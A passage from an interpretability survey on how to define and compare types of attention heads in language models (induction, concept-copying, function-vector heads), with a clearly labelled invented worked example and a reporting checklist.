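The concept induction heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* copy words instead of tokens. To find them, the researchers gave a model random tokens followed by a multi-token word, such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), and then the same random tokens again. They recorded each head's output at the last random token, just before the word should recur. They then inserted this output into a run that had begun with different tokens and measured how much it raised the probability of "ax" after "w".

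A head that raises this probability has probably carried the whole word, not just its first token. It could instead be carrying several arbitrary tokens, so the researchers repeated the test with random tokens in place of the word. With random tokens, the largest effect on the second token was at least three times smaller in all four models they studied.

Token induction heads were identified by their effect on the model's prediction of the next random token. Heads' token and concept induction scores were uncorrelated, and the top heads on each hardly overlapped. The two types of head also attend to different positions. Just before "windowpane" should recur, token heads attend to its first piece, "window", and concept heads to its last, "ane".

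Removing either group of heads from Llama-2-7B left the model able to copy English words, because the other group could still copy them. A researcher who tested only English copying would have concluded that neither group mattered. The nonsense and translation tests described earlier distinguished the two groups. With its 32 strongest token-copying heads removed, the model also paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly.

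Finding either kind of head supports the claim that a model has heads for copying earlier material, but only token heads support a claim about repeating arbitrary tokens. The evidence for two separate types is good in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B.

### Heads that choose between repetitions

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Head 15.1 attended mostly to the most recent earlier repetition, 15.6 attended most to the first, and 15.4 divided its attention roughly equally among the earlier repetitions. Head 15.7 behaved like 15.4 but also attended to the surrounding tokens.

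The standard test with two copies cannot reveal these differences, because the second copy has only one earlier copy to attend to. With seven copies, the last copy has six possible targets, and the result depends on which of them the score counts. If the score adds up attention to all six, ideal versions of 15.1, 15.4 and 15.6 all score 1. If it counts only the latest target, they score 1, 0.17 and 0.

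Attention in some of the heads also depended on the wider context. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third repetition, heads 15.4 and 15.7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, Saanum and Schulz presented three scrambled versions of the phrase three times each, in random order. Head 15.7 attended to all versions equally at first, then mainly to earlier copies of the current one.

Saanum and Schulz suggest that the model was learning which context mattered. Matching several tokens instead of one would also favour the right version, but it would not easily explain why the preference took time to develop. These results, which come from attention patterns in one model, justify describing the heads as induction heads with different preferences. Classifying them as separate functional types would require evidence that their outputs or ablation effects also differ.

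### Heads that change function during training

Function-vector heads carry a summary of a task that the model has inferred from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* scores a head by first averaging its output over many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. The researchers then shuffle the answers in the examples, insert the average output, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

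In 12 models, they compared the top 2% of heads on this score with the top 2% on induction. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5–15% is one to three heads. Two unrelated groups of that size would share 0.4 heads on average. In Pythia-70M, each group has only about one head, so the lack of overlap there is weak evidence that the two types are distinct.

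In most of the models, function-vector heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A typical function-vector head would therefore also count as an induction head if the cut-off were the top 10%, but almost none do when it is the top 2%.

Ablation separates the types better. When the researchers kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt learning from examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did considerable damage. Some of the damage that earlier studies attributed to induction heads may therefore have come from heads that scored high on both measures.

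Another measure is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters. Anyone who claims that a type is important for "in-context learning" needs to specify which of these measures they mean.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are also connected through training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports no change from function-vector heads to induction heads.

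The researchers suggest that the heads may have replaced induction with a better method, or that they may perform both functions and divide their attention between them. They find the first explanation more plausible because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly harms performance. But this does not show that the changed heads have stopped performing induction. One could check by removing them from the fully trained model and testing it on repeated random tokens.

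A head's scores from earlier in training describe only what it did at that point, so its label should refer to a particular checkpoint. This is especially important in comparisons between a finished model and one that is still training.

### Broad types and narrow types

Which of these heads belong to the same type depends on how much the definition includes:

| Head | Finds a repeated token and raises the next one | Finds any similar context and raises what came next | Copies whatever it attends to |
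|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-copying | No | No | No |
| Rhyming | In some examples | Yes | Yes |
| Concept-copying | Weakly, if at all | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing between repetitions | Attention fits, output untested | Attention fits, output untested | Untested |
| Function-vector, after training | Some weakly | Not shown | No, it writes a summary of the task |

The definition in the last column is too broad to be useful. It would include name movers and many other heads, and it doesn't specify where a head attends.

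A broad type is worthwhile when one computation explains several behaviours, as copy suppression does. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything from head 10.7 except copy suppression, they preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for web text. They preserved 95.2% when they restricted only where the head attended and 81.1% when they restricted only what it wrote, so most of what the description leaves out is in the head's output. Separate labels for names and for repeated random tokens would have hidden that the head was doing the same thing in both cases.

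Narrow types let us predict more. We can predict whether removing a head will harm translation or the copying of nonsense if we know whether it is a "concept-copying" or "token-copying" head, but not if we know only that it is an "induction head".

But a narrow description can work almost perfectly on a constructed test and still miss most of what a head does. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends to places that do not belong. They tested it on 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as being in one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. On ordinary text, though, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some were not about places.

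A reasonable rule is to split a type only if the split predicts something new about other heads, texts or models. The distinction between token and concept heads meets this standard in three of the four models tested. Splitting also makes types look less universal. If all ten models in a sample had induction heads but only six had concept-copying ones, only the broad type would be universal in the sample. A paper can report both types by using nested labels, such as "induction head, concept-copying".

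### Degrees of membership and several labels

A yes-or-no label discards information in the scores. Olsson and colleagues note that real heads fall on a continuum, although some clearly score far above chance. For their translation head, which matches prefixes well but copies only weakly, reporting both scores is more informative than deciding whether it is an induction head.

A degree of membership still needs an explanation, because different behaviours can produce the same average score. A head with an average prefix-matching score of 0.50 might give half its attention to every target, or all its attention to half the targets and none to the rest. In the second case, the head may be specialised for certain tokens, which a breakdown of the score by token would show.

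A head with more than one function can reasonably have several labels. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7B is the third-strongest token copier and also attends to the ends of words. In both Llama models in the dual-route study, the strongest concept-copying head is also the strongest function-vector head.

The two functions are nevertheless distinct. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers moved the outputs of concept-copying heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one. The model then translated the word from the first prompt into Chinese. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word. Because these experiments moved the outputs of many heads at once, they don't show how a single head combines the two functions.

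If heads can have several labels, the counts for each type can add up to more than the number of heads. Ablation results also become harder to assign to one type. Leaving out heads with more than one label isolates each function but ignores the heads that combine functions, so it is best to report results with and without those heads.

### Which models count as independent

As with the name circuit in Pythia, models from one family provide weaker evidence than unrelated models. The study of function-vector heads covered twelve models from three families: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B.

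A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With n models in equal families of m, and a correlation of ρ between results within a family,

effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For twelve models in three families of four, the effective number is 12 if ρ is 0, 4.8 if ρ is 0.5 and 3 if ρ is 1. Researchers rarely know ρ, so they should at least report how many models and how many families had heads of the type.

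**Shared data.** Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with one training run each, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. They therefore trained some small models on a different dataset, of books only, and found that induction heads formed in the same way. Using the same criterion, Tom Lieberum also found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which other organisations had built.

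Heads in different models may use the same mechanism because the models share a design choice. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position's key could include information from the previous token. Even one-layer models then went through the same abrupt change in training that accompanies induction heads in deeper models. They also saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 find their target by calculating positions, a method that the design of their own models ruled out.

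In **distillation**, a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. This can make two models behave alike without giving them matching heads, but if the new model starts with some of the old one's layers, it can inherit their heads too. Saldaña Ulloa found no significant effect from removing the top induction head in either GPT-2 small or DistilGPT-2, but these are not two independent results, because DistilGPT-2 was distilled from GPT-2 small.

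Related models are still useful for studying the effect of size, because their training data can be held constant. Trott found that larger Pythia models developed previous-token attention earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher maximum. Differences in data cannot explain this, although the higher maximum may partly reflect the larger number of heads. When Trott used another measure of previous-token attention, the results were similar for timing but not for the heads' positions, so the timing finding is more robust.

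Even a sample of many families may not represent language models in general. Trott points out that commercial and research interests determine which models exist, so existing models are not a representative sample of those one could train. Bali and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same heads. A study of random seeds can answer that, but it provides little evidence about teams that make different choices.

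### A worked example with two invented models

Suppose two laboratories independently trained models A and B on different data. Model A has 12 layers of 12 heads, and model B has 24 layers of 16 heads. A researcher wants to know whether A's head 6.3 and B's head 11.9 are both induction heads. The cut-offs come from an earlier set of models. All the numbers below are invented.

| Test | Model A, head 6.3 | Model B, head 11.9 | Cut-off or null baseline |
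|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching, two copies of 50 random tokens | 0.82 | 0.74 | Cut-off 0.30; highest score of any head on non-repeating text 0.05 in A, 0.08 in B |
| Logit copying score | 0.71 | 0.64 | Cut-off 0.30 |
| Eigenvalue copying ratio | 0.88 | 0.41 | 95% of random matrices between −0.20 and 0.20 |
| Attention to the target after blocking the strongest previous-token head | Falls from 0.82 to 0.09 | Falls from 0.74 to 0.61 | Blocking a random early head changes it by less than 0.03 |
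| Effect of mean ablation on repetition, translation and choosing names | 0.45, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.12, 0.03, 0.02 | Largest effect of 24 random heads on repetition: 0.06 in A, 0.04 in B |
| Effect on repetition of removing all heads above both cut-offs | 0.91 (3 heads) | 0.87 (5 heads) | Random groups of the same size: at most 0.10 in A, 0.07 in B |
| Similarity of attention patterns on ordinary text, without the first token | 0.58 with 11.9, its best match | Best match is A's head 7.1 | Best match with random mixtures of heads: 0.55 |
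| Matching dictionary features | 18 of 40 features have a match in B's layer 11 | Supplies 9 of the 18 matches | About 1 of the 18 after shuffling; 22 of 40 match in a second dictionary for A |
| Share of heads above both cut-offs | 2.1% | 1.3% | – |
| Relative depth, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |

Both heads attend to the right token and raise its logit. Their ablation effects have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so removing either one harms the same kind of task. However, model A depends much more on its single head than model B does. When the researcher removes all the heads above the cut-offs, both models lose most of their ability to repeat.

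The evidence on mechanism is weaker. Head 6.3 clearly depends on one previous-token head, while 11.9 keeps most of its attention on the target even without the strongest previous-token head in B. Several other previous-token heads may be supplying the information, or 11.9 may be finding the target in another way. Blocking all the previous-token heads in B would help to distinguish these possibilities.

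The heads do not qualify as exact counterparts either. The similarity of 0.58 is barely above the null baseline, and the match is not mutual. The features show that the heads write some of the same information, but half of the matching features belong to other heads in B. The heads' similar depths are weak evidence, since this can easily happen by chance.

The strongest claim that the table supports is:

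> Models A and B each have at least one head that scores above 0.30 for both prefix matching and copying on a sequence of 50 random tokens shown twice. In each model, removing one of these high-scoring heads harms the model's ability to repeat the tokens more than removing any one of 24 randomly chosen heads. Removing all the high-scoring heads eliminates at least 87% of the model's advantage over guessing.

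This is a claim about shared behaviour, with evidence that both models use the heads. It would be false to add that the heads share a mechanism or that every induction head in A has a counterpart in B. Two models are also too few to establish that most language models have such heads.

If head 11.9 had a copying score of −0.40 instead of 0.64, only the claim about attention patterns would hold for this pair. The other heads above the cut-offs in B could still support the claim that both models have an induction head.

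### Reporting checklist

- Claim: state which property the heads share, whether the claim is about one head per model or all heads, and what result would refute it.
- Models: list the families, sizes, checkpoints and random seeds, and any shared data, architecture or distillation.
- Inputs: describe the text, its length, the number of repetitions, the tokenizers and the treatment of the first token.
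- Score: give the formula, the positions included in the average, and the scores of all heads.
- Cut-off: explain how and on which models it was chosen, and show the counts at higher and lower values.
- Null: report what random heads, random weights or non-repeating text would score after the same selection process.
- Causal test: name the ablation method, the heads removed, the tasks and the random heads used for comparison.
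- Failures: list the models without the type, the heads on which tests disagreed, and the tests that gave no clear result.
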